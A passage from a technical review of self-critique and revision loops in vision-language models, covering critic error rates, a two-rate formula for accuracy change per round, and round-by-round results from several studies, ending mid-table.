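3. **Bind.** A final call receives the observation and the two answers in random order, with no indication of which was the draft. It selects the answer that the observation supports. Here that is seven, so the procedure withdraws its approval of six. If the call had selected six, the approval would have stood.

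The procedure uses the second answer only to locate the disagreement, which is sensible because a model's second attempt is no more trustworthy than its first. The Measure step leaves out both answers, and false acceptance rose by 3.0 points when the researchers included them. If the second attempt also gives six, however, the procedure has no disagreement to examine, and the hidden-answer experiment suggests that this will happen often.

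The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting figures. Both compare MirageCheck with the strongest alternative, in which the model describes the relevant findings before it sees the draft. False acceptance falls from 59.40% to 44.77% (14.6 points) when averaged over the six models, but from 58.89% to 39.51% (19.4 points) when averaged over the five datasets. Both averages weight the same 30 model-dataset combinations equally, so they should be identical.

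Most of the mismatch is in the figures for MirageCheck. The smaller drop is safer to quote because it is in the paper's abstract and because the results by model also reproduce the 71.0% for ordinary checking, whereas the results by dataset give 72.9%.

MirageCheck also rejects more right answers. Judging by the results for each model, the false rejection rate rises from about 19% with ordinary checking to 36%. Balanced accuracy rises slightly, from 55.2% to 59.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Rejecting more often doesn't fully explain this gain. On one dataset, withdrawing the same number of approvals at random lowered balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 55.3%, while MirageCheck raised it to 64.2%.

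In the five-turn loop, MirageCheck prevented the ordinary loop's accuracy losses but barely improved on the drafts. Final accuracy was 41.27%, compared with 41.20% for the drafts, a gain of about four answers in 6,000. Half of its advantage over the ordinary loop came from one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. For MedGemma, the share of wrong drafts that received at least one approval rose on three of the five datasets. MirageCheck needed an average of 9.17 requests per answer on the two datasets where the researchers recorded this, so keeping the drafts would have given nearly the same accuracy with far fewer requests.

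### How far the medical results carry over to ordinary images

Models seem to be worse at rejecting wrong answers about medical images. Jin and colleagues compared two medical benchmarks with two general ones and found that five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points more often on the medical ones. Subtracting this gap from 71% would put false acceptance on general images at roughly 37% to 49%. This estimate is rough because the comparison used samples and the benchmarks may differ in more than their subject. The researchers give the gap as a reason for studying medicine and don't claim that medical content causes it.

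Other evidence makes the contrast less clear. *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often small VLMs judged their own answers correctly, either accepting a right one or sending a wrong one back. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right 64.2% of the time on questions about ordinary photographs and 63.9% on medical images. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 65.6% and 69.4%, so the medical questions were, if anything, easier to check.

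This measure combines both kinds of error, which can make it misleading. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 82.9% on school science questions, but 79.8% of its direct answers there were already right, so accepting everything would have scored nearly as well. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a checker that always gives the more common verdict:

value added = accuracy of verdicts − larger of (share right, share wrong)

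By this measure, checking added roughly 3 points on the science questions and about 8 on the photographs, where 56.6% of direct answers were wrong.

The wording of the check also matters. Zhu and colleagues tried five direct yes/no prompts with the same model and photographs, and final accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 52.4%. No prompt was best on every kind of question. A false acceptance rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for the same model with another.

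All of these models are small. In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested larger ones, including the leading commercial models of late 2025. They used GPT-5 to plant one error in each of 1,997 chains of reasoning about images, and people checked the results. The models had to classify each error as one of perception, knowledge, reasoning or understanding the question. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 66.7%. When "no error" was also an option, its score fell to 61.4%, while GPT-5.2 scored 58.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55.2%.

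Some open models' scores fell far more when they could answer that nothing was wrong. GLM-4.6V fell from 50.2% to 28.7%, and LLaMA-4-Maverick from 39.5% to 18.1%. A model also loses the point if it notices an error but misclassifies it, so these scores aren't false acceptance rates. The test can't measure false rejection, because every chain contained an error.

GPT-5.2 answered 87.0% of the original questions correctly when it had classified the planted error correctly, and 71.5% when it hadn't. This fits the medical findings, since a model is a worse critic on the questions it is more likely to get wrong. Newer models may well do better on the test overall, but this pattern could persist even if both scores rise.

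### Where critiques go wrong

*VISCO*, the source of the LookBack method in the previous section, gives a closer view of critique because people marked all 5,604 steps in its answers. The final result is wrong in 502 answers, 179 reach the right result through a faulty step, and 964 contain no error. The model has to judge each step, explain what is wrong with the faulty ones, and judge the final answer.

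Wu and colleagues calculate an F1 score for each of these tasks, treating errors as the thing to detect, and combine them:

score = (F1 for answers × F1 for steps × F1 for explanations)^(1/3)

A model that guesses the verdicts but can't explain them scores low. GPT-4o, the best of the models tested, scored 63.0 on answers, 57.2 on steps and 39.8 on explanations, for a combined 52.4. It was much better at detecting that something was wrong than at identifying the mistake. A human annotator scored 86.5, but had the correct answers to hand.

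Human and model critiques lead to clearly different corrections. The table gives the correction score from the previous section, which is negative when a model makes right answers wrong at a higher rate than it corrects wrong ones.

| Model | With a human-written critique | With its own critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | 52.7 | 5.4 |
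| LLaVA-OV-72B | 33.4 | −10.2 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the critique is the bottleneck, and these models were clearly able to use a good one. But the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of human critiques, because they include a correct verdict on the final answer. That verdict also shows which answers should be left alone, and a deployed system wouldn't have it.

The critiques failed in three typical ways, two of which came up in the previous section. The models had trouble criticising claims about the image, which people criticised slightly better than logic. Even on tasks that mainly test reasoning, misperception accounted for 38% of the faulty critiques the researchers examined and contributed to another 22%. The models also flagged too few answers as wrong. About 31% were wrong, but GPT-4o flagged 24% and LLaVA-1.6-34B only 5.7%.

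When models did find an error, they tended to treat the later steps as wrong too. In a loop, this can remove correct details. For example, if a draft miscounts the cars but then correctly describes the van as white, the critic may prompt the model to change the colour as well.

LookBack addresses the first two failures by having the model answer its small questions and the original question from the image before writing the critique. The combined critique score rose by 5.5 to 13.5 points for the four models tested, and the average gain was larger for perception (13.4 points) than for reasoning (7.1). The models also flagged answers more often, at rates between 31% and 34%.

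The method is less useful for faulty logic, which a question about the image often can't settle. It can also fail when a question leaves out context. One answer mentioned a blue car in the first of four images, but the model's question referred only to "the blue car", so the critique was wrong.

Zhu and colleagues got the opposite result from a similar idea. When their 3-billion-parameter model wrote and answered its own checking questions, accuracy on questions about tables went from 52.8% with no check to 53.7% with one question and 51.4% with three. The smallest model in the LookBack test had 8 billion parameters, and it checked several sentences of reasoning, which contain more separate claims than a short answer. Small questions probably help when they isolate a claim the model can read from the image, but otherwise they mainly add opportunities for new errors.

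### Measuring a critic's two error rates

The published rates vary too much to apply to a new system. Measuring the critic directly is better and takes only a set of questions with known answers and one or two model calls per question.

1. **Collect real drafts.** Choose images and questions like those the system will receive, and run the actual draft prompt. Errors planted by hand, or taken from another model, are a poor substitute because a model may be more lenient towards its own.
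2. **Label and freeze them.** Mark each draft right or wrong against the known answer. If a text model does the marking, check a sample by hand. Don't show the known answer to the critic.
3. **Run the critic as the loop will run it.** Use the same prompt, image size and conversation history. With the prompt sequence in the previous section, NO CHANGE counts as an acceptance and any requested correction as a rejection. Record unusable outputs separately.
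4. **Calculate the two rates separately.** False acceptance is the number of accepted wrong drafts divided by all wrong drafts. False rejection is the number of rejected right drafts divided by all right drafts.

Suppose that 300 of 400 drafts are right and the critic gives these verdicts:

| Drafts | Accepted | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 right | 270 | 30 | False rejection: 10% |
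| 100 wrong | 60 | 40 | False acceptance: 60% |

The critic judges 310 of the 400 drafts correctly, or 77.5%, which is only slightly better than the 75% it would have scored by accepting every draft. Of the 70 drafts it sends for revision, 30 were already right.

The number of wrong drafts usually limits how precise the measured rates are. With 100 wrong drafts, the 95% margin of error on a rate near one half is about 10 percentage points. If the model's drafts are right 90% of the time, collecting 100 wrong ones takes about 1,000 questions. When several critique prompts are compared, the best one's score will be partly luck if it is measured on the same questions used to choose it, so it is better to choose the prompt on one half of the questions and measure its rates on the other half.

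Two further checks are worth the effort. The first is to read a sample of the critiques that correctly rejected a wrong draft and count how many identify the actual error. GPT-4o's low score for explanations suggests that few may do so, and a revision based on the wrong objection is unlikely to fix the answer. The second is to give the critic a conflicting answer for some of the drafts it approved, as Jin and colleagues did with Phi-4. If it approves both "six" and "seven" for the same car park, at least one approval is wrong, so the test works even when nobody knows the true count.

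## Calculating how accuracy changes with each round

Whether a loop raises accuracy depends on the critic's error rates, how many drafts were right to begin with, and what revision does to those drafts. Given the starting accuracy, two more rates are enough to calculate the change in accuracy after a round. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that the round makes right. The error-introduction rate, b, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

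### The two-rate model

If accuracy before a round is a, then a(1 − b) of the answers were right and stay right, and (1 − a)c were wrong and become right:

next accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

A round therefore helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils:

(1 − a)c > ab

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 70% accuracy, and each round of revision corrects 20% of the wrong answers (c = 0.20) and spoils 5% of the right ones (b = 0.05). The first round corrects 60 of the 300 wrong answers and spoils 35 of the 700 right ones, so accuracy rises to 72.5%. If the rates stay the same, accuracy reaches 74.4% after two rounds and 75.8% after three.

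The gains shrink because each round leaves fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. They stop when the two flows are equal, which happens at

ceiling = c / (b + c)

or 80% in this example. Subtracting the ceiling from both sides of the first equation gives the speed of approach:

next accuracy − ceiling = (1 − b − c) × (accuracy − ceiling)

Here each round leaves three quarters of the remaining gap, which goes from 10 points to 7.5, 5.6 and 4.2.

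These rates are realistic for a good current VLM. *AhaPro* (2026) compares models' initial and final answers to Chinese picture puzzles. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of its 101 wrong answers and lost 6 of its 101 right ones, so c was about 0.23 and b about 0.06. Other models correct far fewer of their errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected only 3 of 99 wrong answers on the same puzzles. It had no net gain after the researchers excluded a correction from one form of an answer to a closely related form. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that VLMs prompted to correct themselves rarely change an answer, whether it was right or wrong. When both rates are near zero, the ceiling hardly matters because accuracy would take very many rounds to approach it.

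### Why a loop can help a weak model and harm a strong one

At the same rates, a model that starts at 90% gets worse. One round corrects 20 of its 100 wrong answers but makes 45 of its 900 right ones wrong, so accuracy falls to 87.5%. Further rounds would lower it towards the same 80% limit.

The break-even condition can also be written as c > b × a/(1 − a). *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that the multiplier, a/(1 − a), rises steeply with accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the correction rate has to be more than 3 times the error-introduction rate, and at 95% it has to be more than 19 times. At 95%, a loop that changes more than one in 19 right answers to wrong ones will lose accuracy even if it corrects every error.

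*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured both rates for eleven text models by asking each question a second time. The table gives three of its results on school mathematics problems. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | b | c | c needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 20% |
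| Llama3-70B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 2.7% | 48.1% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 47% |

GPT-4 Turbo changed right answers to wrong ones less than half as often as Llama3-8B, but it still lost accuracy because it had so few wrong answers to correct. A high starting accuracy doesn't rule out a gain, as Llama3-70B's results show. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), Phi-4-reasoning-plus started with 1,220 right answers out of 1,319. It corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers but changed 31 right answers to wrong ones, for a net loss of four.

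*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) derives the same break-even rule but finds a stricter boundary in practice. Among the text models tested, self-correction avoided a loss of accuracy only where b was below about 0.5%. Three models met this condition (o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.6), while GPT-5 was among those whose accuracy fell. When GPT-4o-mini was prompted to verify first, its b fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2.

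The 0.5% boundary probably reflects the particular models and questions Liu and Meng used. Under the rule, a model at 70% accuracy with a correction rate of 20% does not lose accuracy unless b exceeds 8.6%, and Llama3-8B gained seven points with a b of 8.3%. Their result with GPT-4o-mini is more useful because it shows that a prompt can stop the losses. The prompt produced little gain, though, and Liu and Meng suspect that raising c requires training.

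### How false acceptance limits correction

In a loop that revises only the answers its critic rejects, each rate is a product of two steps:

c = (1 − false acceptance) × share of rejected wrong answers that the revision makes right

b = false rejection × share of rejected right answers that the revision makes wrong

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses the same breakdown for a system that checks chemical claims against reference values. If there is a decision step, its effect belongs in the second factor of each product.

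The critic in the 400-draft example above accepted 60% of wrong drafts and rejected 10% of right ones. If the reviser fixes half of the wrong drafts it receives and spoils half of the right ones, then c = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and b = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the rates in the worked example. A perfect reviser would raise c to at most 0.40, because it never receives the 60% of wrong drafts that the critic accepts. With the 71% false acceptance rate that Jin and colleagues measured on medical images, c could not exceed 0.29.

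It is tempting to make the critic harsher. Yang and colleagues tried this with Llama3-8B by comparing the repeated question with one prompt that urged confidence in the first answer and another that asked for errors. These are the mathematics results, with the ceilings calculated from the rates:

| Prompt | c | b | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 32.9% | 6.5% | 84% |
| Question repeated | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% |
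| Critique | 47.9% | 22.3% | 68% |

The critique prompt added three points of correction but fourteen points of losses, and its ceiling is below the model's starting accuracy of 71%. It also had the lowest ceiling on the other two sets of questions. On mathematics, the confidence prompt would reach about the same accuracy as the repeated question, but more slowly.

The ceiling depends only on the ratio of c to b, so halving b raises it as much as doubling c. Halving b is often easier, because a revision prompt that allows the model to keep its answer can do it without changing the critic. The text reviewers mentioned earlier wrongly rejected many correct answers, but the revision step kept most of those answers, so b stayed just under 6%.

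### Working backwards from published totals

Many papers report accuracy before and after a loop but not the two rates. Readers can sometimes estimate the rates if the paper also gives the number of errors the loop corrected. In the five-turn medical loop, 41 of every 100 drafts were correct. By the estimate in the previous section, the loop made 3.5 to 6 of those 41 wrong, so its error-introduction rate was about 8% to 15%.

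This figure is inferred from averages, and Jin and colleagues don't report it. It covers all five turns, so the loss per turn would be around 2% to 3% if it were evenly spread. It also averages over large differences between models. In a related run on two of the datasets, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 17.2 points while HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B changed by 0.3.

Even so, it shows that a low starting accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain. At 41%, accuracy rises if the correction rate exceeds 0.7 times the error-introduction rate. That is about as low as the threshold gets in practice, but the loop's correction rate still fell short of it.

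We can learn very little from the number of right answers before and after a round without some information about corrections. Reitich works through the GPT-4 result from Huang and colleagues, where one round of self-correction reduced the number of right answers on 200 mathematics problems from 191 to 183. The round might have corrected none of the nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled seventeen, so the correction rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

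The exception is when the experimenters stop the loop at the first right answer. Then b is zero, the ceiling is 100%, and accuracy can only rise. At the worked example's rates, five rounds would raise accuracy from 70% to 90%, compared with 78% for a deployed loop.

Builders who measure the two rates themselves should expect wide margins of error. In the 400-draft example, with 300 right and 100 wrong, the same rates produce 20 corrections and 15 losses. If corrections and losses were equally likely, a split at least that favourable would occur about one time in four. So a test large enough to estimate the critic's rates reasonably well can still be too small to show whether the loop helps.

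### How well constant rates fit the data

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the same ceiling and rate of approach, then test them. They estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. They tested some of the 64 combinations of eight text models and eight datasets. The predicted curves look close to the measured ones, but the paper doesn't quantify the errors.

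Two of their checks are more persuasive than the curves. Llama3-8B's rates stayed nearly constant from round to round. When the researchers artificially set its starting accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%, its accuracy converged on the same final value, as the formula requires. The formula also covered a case in which revision made answers worse. With the prompt "Are you sure?", the model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell towards a limit below its starting point.

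However, their procedure favoured the formula. Each round received the latest answer but no earlier answers or critiques, and the models sampled their responses with some randomness, so every wrong answer had a new chance of being corrected in each round. In a loop with greedy decoding, like Volcano's, a wrong answer that comes back unchanged has no further chance of correction.

The derivation also extends constant rates from a single question to the average over a whole dataset without justification. Constant rates are a fair assumption for one question if the model receives only its last answer. But if some errors are easier to correct than others, the easier ones tend to be corrected first, so the average correction rate for the remaining errors falls even though the rate for each question stays the same.

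Most of the direct evidence for this comes from code, where a test suite identifies the failures. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that models repaired about 77% of name errors (references to something undefined) but only 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives the wrong result. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), syntax and runtime errors often disappeared quickly while logic errors persisted, and models without built-in reasoning levelled off early.

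In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, the clearest of these studies, GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had up to ten attempts to repair their own programs, and 53% of the total improvement came at the first repair attempt. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. So the models mostly repaired programs for tasks they could already do some of the time.

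About 38% of the programs that never recovered were identical across all ten attempts. The share was about 49% when the model was also given its full history of attempts, and on the hardest tasks the history lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 points. This looks like anchoring on earlier answers, though the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

There is less evidence of this kind for images, but it supports the same conclusion. The medical VLMs, for instance, usually repeated their error when they answered again without seeing the draft. A builder also can't easily tell from the text which errors a model is unable to correct. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found a signal inside language models that predicts which errors they can correct, but nothing in their visible behaviour did.

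### Fixable and unfixable errors

A small change to the model captures most of this. Suppose the 300 wrong answers in the worked example are of two kinds. In 100 of the images, the VLM can read the necessary detail, and it corrects 60% of those errors in each round. In the other 200, the encoder lost the detail, so the VLM corrects none. The first round still corrects 60 of the 300 answers, so that round alone can't show whether the errors are of one kind or two.

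Accuracy in later rounds depends on whether the model can correct answers that were right before it revised them. It might be able to, since it has already answered those questions correctly once. Or the answers might stay wrong, for example because a mistaken critique led the model to an answer that it keeps accepting.

| Round | Constant rates | Two kinds of error, spoiled answers fixable | Two kinds of error, spoiled answers stay wrong |
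|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 74.4% | 73.4% | 71.3% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

In the middle column, the second round adds 0.9 points instead of 1.9, and the third adds 0.3 instead of 1.4. Accuracy can't rise above 73.8%, and the first round provides nearly two thirds of the total possible gain. A forecast of 80% based on that round would be at least 6.2 points too high.

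In the last column, accuracy peaks after one round and then falls below the draft's accuracy, because fewer fixable errors remain while revision keeps making right answers wrong. This column is deliberately pessimistic, since b would probably fall too once the loop had spoiled the right answers that were easiest to overturn. Constant rates can't produce a rise followed by a fall as long as b + c is less than 1, so a measured peak larger than the sampling error is evidence that the rates are changing.

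Splitting questions into groups improves real predictions too. Reitich had text models perform two different operations in sequence, and predicted the final accuracy by combining the rates measured separately for each operation. Using one pair of rates for all questions made the prediction 12 points too high for pairs of linear equations and 11 points too high for the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each group reduced these errors to 2 and 6 points. Counting, text reading and colour would be natural groups to try for a VLM.

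The rates also depend on the whole procedure, not just the language model. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained material written by another model, it broke 100. Anyone who changes the critique prompt, the image size or the mix of questions has to measure the rates again.

The direct way to test for unfixable errors is to run a second round on labelled questions and recalculate c from the answers that are still wrong. In the middle column of the table, c drops from 20% to 16%, a difference within the margin of error even with 1,000 questions. Counting the wrong answers that come back unchanged is easier and often more informative. If most of them are still the same after two rounds, such as "six cars" for an image of seven, a third round of the same loop is unlikely to correct them.

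## Accuracy measured round by round

In most published results on image tasks, accuracy either rises for a round or two and then barely changes, or drops sharply in the first round and doesn't recover. The revision loops that improve accuracy usually give the model a new view of the image, such as an enlarged crop, or a specific list of things to check. Several of the largest gains start from suspiciously low baselines, so repeated revision may explain little of the improvement.

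### Three kinds of feedback on the same images

*Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?* (Liao, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) tested four VLMs on naming what was in a marked region of an image, such as a sink or a bathtub. It used 100 images from each of two collections, ADE20k and COCO. The VLMs then revised their answers with three kinds of feedback.

In plain self-correction, the researchers prompted the model to review its answer carefully and refine it. In the crop check, the same model received a crop of the marked region, judged whether its answer fitted, and answered again if it didn't. In the third version, they used the answer key to tell the model whether it was right. The table gives the results for two of the eight combinations of model and image collection.

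| Model and images | Feedback | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ADE20k | Plain self-correction | 35.9% | 30.9% | 29.6% | 28.5% | – |
| LLaVA-1.5, ADE20k | Crop check | 35.9% | 38.0% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 40.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, ADE20k | Answer key | 35.9% | 45.4% | 48.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4V, COCO | Plain self-correction | 40.9% | 30.9% | 36.6% | 32.8% | – |
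| GPT-4V, COCO | Crop check | 40.9% | 43.9% | 44.9% | 45.4% | – |
| GPT-4V, COCO | Answer key | 40.9% | 52.7% | 56.5% | 57.8% | – |

Plain self-correction lowered accuracy by an average of 6.8 points in the first round across all eight combinations. Only CogVLM on COCO improved. On a related task in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026), a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, fell from 79.6% to 17.0% when it repeatedly revised a box drawn on the image.

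The crop check raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points in the first round, 1.1 in the second and 0.1 in the third. The second round therefore helped nearly as much as the first, although Liao and colleagues write that most of the improvement came from the first. The three open models ran for two more rounds and gained another 0.3 points in the fourth and 0.4 in the fifth. Two of the eight combinations lost a little accuracy in the first round and recovered in later ones. With 100 images per collection, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

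In the answer-key experiments, the loop stops at the first right answer, so any rise in accuracy comes from corrected answers. On ADE20k, LLaVA-1.5 corrected 15% of its wrong answers in the first round, then 5%, 7%, 1% and 2% of the remaining wrong answers in the next four rounds. A mixture of fixable and unfixable errors would produce this kind of decline. Even with a perfect critic, 47% of the answers were still wrong after five rounds.

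Some of those errors may come from the scoring. The researchers matched each open model's free text to the nearest label on a fixed list, which includes near-synonyms such as "grass" and "field". Even when they told LLaVA-1.5 the right label, it scored 94.8%.

The crop check also had the advantage of human-annotated region outlines, which many deployed systems lack. In the car park example, nobody has marked the space behind the van. The later conference version, *Can Large Vision-Language Models Correct Semantic Grounding Errors By Themselves?* (2025), reports a higher maximum gain of 8.4 points and adds that GPT-4V and GPT-4o made limited use of the answer key even after several rounds.

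### Cropping where the model seems uncertain

If nobody has marked the right region, the loop has to find it. Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, use the model's own uncertainty for this. They calculate a score from four signals:

u = 0.30 × token entropy + 0.25 × attention spread + 0.25 × disagreement + 0.20 × hedging

Token entropy is high when the model assigns similar probabilities to many possible next words. Attention spread is high when the model's attention is scattered across the image. Disagreement measures how much the answer differs in meaning from other sampled answers to the same question. Hedging is the share of words such as "possibly" and "appears". The researchers chose the weights by theoretical reasoning and recommend testing them. In the formula as written, token entropy and attention spread could exceed 1 and outweigh the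 other terms, so the program presumably rescales them.

When the score is 0.3 or higher, the loop finds parts of the image that received less than a fifth of the peak attention. It enlarges two crops, by 1.5 and 2 times, and asks the model a narrow question about each, such as whether a fork is visible. Fixed rules then change or remove contradicted claims, add new details, and insert a hedging word where the result is unclear. The loop stops when the score falls below 0.3 or barely changes, or after three rounds.

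Sanogo and Ardiccioni tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 3,000 hardest POPE questions.

| Round | Mean uncertainty | Samples below 0.3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | – | 75.9% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 35% | 78.7% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 68% | 79.8% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 82% | 80.6% |

Uncertainty falls and accuracy rises here, but the uncertainty score measures only the model's confidence, which can be high when the answer is wrong. For example, a model that strongly associates dinner tables with forks may confidently report a fork that isn't there. Sanogo and Ardiccioni call a sample converged once its score is below 0.3, whether or not the answer is right. 82% of samples had converged and 80.6% of answers were right, but the similarity of these figures is a coincidence, because the two groups needn't contain the same questions.

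The loop can raise the score it is meant to lower. In one example, the model first answers that a car is black, then checks a crop and answers that the car "appears" dark-coloured, "possibly" black or dark blue, citing a shadow. Those two hedging words in a 23-word answer add about 0.017 to the score. The effect is small, but it penalises the model for following the loop's rule and could send a suitably cautious answer back for another round. The discussion of this example treats the *absence* of hedging as a warning sign, contradicting the formula, which penalises hedging. If the car really was black, the revision also lost a correct detail.

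The accuracy gains of 2.8, 1.1 and 0.8 points in the first three rounds correspond to 84, 33 and 24 questions. The gains shrink partly because fewer questions went through each later round, at most 65% in the second and at most 32% in the third. Among those questions, accuracy rose by at least 1.7 points in the second round and 2.5 in the third, so the later rounds were still useful.

The loop also made some right answers wrong. The model's share of "yes" answers fell from 68.2% to 56.4%, closer to the correct share of 50%. Together with the accuracies, this drop implies about 247 more correct "no" answers and 106 fewer correct "yes" answers. Over three rounds, the loop therefore corrected at least 34% of the wrong drafts and made at least 5% of the right ones wrong. These estimates are rough because the published F1 scores don't quite fit the other figures. The published scores rise from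 77.5 to 82.4, but the accuracies and "yes" shares imply a rise from 79.6 to 81.8.

The baseline is weak for a 2025 model. It scores only 1.5 points above InstructBLIP's result in the original 2023 POPE study on the hardest questions, and 2.4 points below it on randomly chosen objects. Answering "yes" too often is a systematic error that almost any sceptical review of the answers would reduce.

However, the crops seem to contribute. Accuracy was 78.1% when the model looked again at the original resolution, so magnification accounts for about half of the total gain. Without the uncertainty guidance, accuracy was 77.2%, still higher than the draft's.

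On MMHal-Bench's 96 open-ended questions, the hallucination rate fell from 38.5% to 28.7%, a drop of about nine questions. Vague answers can score well on that test, so some of the improvement may come from the added hedging.

### Gains from a second look

Yang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gain with H-GIVR, which they tested on five sets of image questions in *History-Guided Iterative Visual Reasoning with Self-Correction*. The model first describes the image, then answers the question with that description in the prompt. It answers again with its earlier answers listed but no written critique of them, and it writes a new description after every second answer. The loop stops when an answer repeats, or after ten answers.

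On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 40.2% to 85.1%. The starting figure is hard to believe, because in the earlier study by Zhu and colleagues the smaller 3-billion-parameter version answered 79.8% of school science questions correctly without a critique-and-revision loop.

Another reason to doubt the H-GIVR results is that Gemma 3, an unrelated model, had the same baseline of 40.16%, and both models scored 40.75% when told to think step by step. Two different models are unlikely to match to two decimal places twice. A fault in the prompt or in the way the program extracted answers could explain the matches.

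Testing the parts separately supports this suspicion. Averaged over the five sets, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 40.1% alone, 70.9% with one image description added and 72.8% with the full loop. Repetition therefore accounted for 1.8 of the nearly 33 points gained. Repeating the answers without any descriptions produced 72.1%, so either change alone fixed most of whatever was wrong with the baseline.

The stopping test is also weak on multiple-choice questions. With two options, some answer must repeat by the third attempt, whether or not it is right. In one of the paper's examples, the model answers A, then B, then B again, and the loop returns B.

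Yang and colleagues also filled the list of earlier answers with wrong ones, and Llama 3.2 scored 83.3%, compared with 78.9% in the normal loop. They conclude that wrong answers in the history don't mislead the model. But choosing those answers required the answer key, and the prompt lets the model pick a new answer if it thinks the listed ones are wrong, which on a two-option question leaves only the right one.

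A more conventional loop also did well on images of tables. In *Cycle-of-Thought*, Gautam and Harit (2026) had eight open VLMs draft an answer, then criticise and revise it for up to three rounds. For the critique, they prompted the model to check the row, the column and the value where they meet, which suits tables because reading the neighbouring cell is a common error.

All eight models improved on all three main sets of questions. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 73.0% to 75.9% on 2,062 questions about Wikipedia tables, and from 93.9% to 95.0% on 1,500 questions about scanned documents. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 13.0 points on the Wikipedia questions. Most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds.

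Part of this gain doesn't depend on the critique. When Gautam and Harit removed it and had the model just refine its answer, the accuracy gain was still between a fifth and just over half of the gain with the full loop. The way they worded the prompts may also contribute. They ask the model only for an answer based on the image when it drafts, but for a clear and concise one when it revises. Because they score answers by exact match after minor clean-up, a shorter version of the same answer could count as a correction.

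The gains are surprisingly consistent. At a starting accuracy of 93.9%, a loop raises accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 15 times the rate at which it spoils right ones, which would be impressive for an 8-billion-parameter model judging its own work. The published algorithm also lists the correct answer among its inputs and defines a symbol for flexible text matching, but none of its steps uses either. They may be left over from the scoring code. If the program used the correct answer to decide when to stop, the gains would be partly oracle selection, so the code is worth checking before relying on these results.

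In *From Stages to States* (2026), three models repeatedly re-evaluated and updated a written record of their reasoning. One round added 2.0 to 3.6 points on M³CoT, a set of difficult reasoning questions, but at most 0.5 points on ScienceQA. At the best later rounds, the M³CoT gains reached 2.2 to 4.9 points. Scores fluctuated slightly after the early rise, so choosing the best round after seeing them slightly overstates the later gains.

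Accuracy that scores only the verdict can also miss improvements in the explanation. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) describes ARMOR, a system that detects robot failures. ARMOR's reasoning improved by 40% after one round. In one example, it detected the failure correctly from the start but explained it wrongly. Later rounds made the explanation consistent with the verdict, then accurate.

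### Easy tasks, hard tasks and regression to the mean

*The self-critique paradox* (2025) reports a small test by Snorkel AI, a company that works on training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini each attempted 50 visual reasoning tasks, then criticised and revised their answers five times. Overall accuracy fell by 10%. Snorkel AI then classed a task as easy for a model if its first score was at least 75%, and hard if it was below 35%.

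| Model | Tasks | First score | After five rounds | Improved | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Easy | 98.1% | 56.9% | 0 | 8 |
| o4-mini | Easy | 94.2% | 78.4% | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hard | 0% | 60.0% | 3 | 0 |
| o4-mini | Hard | 0% | 20.0% | 1 | 0 |

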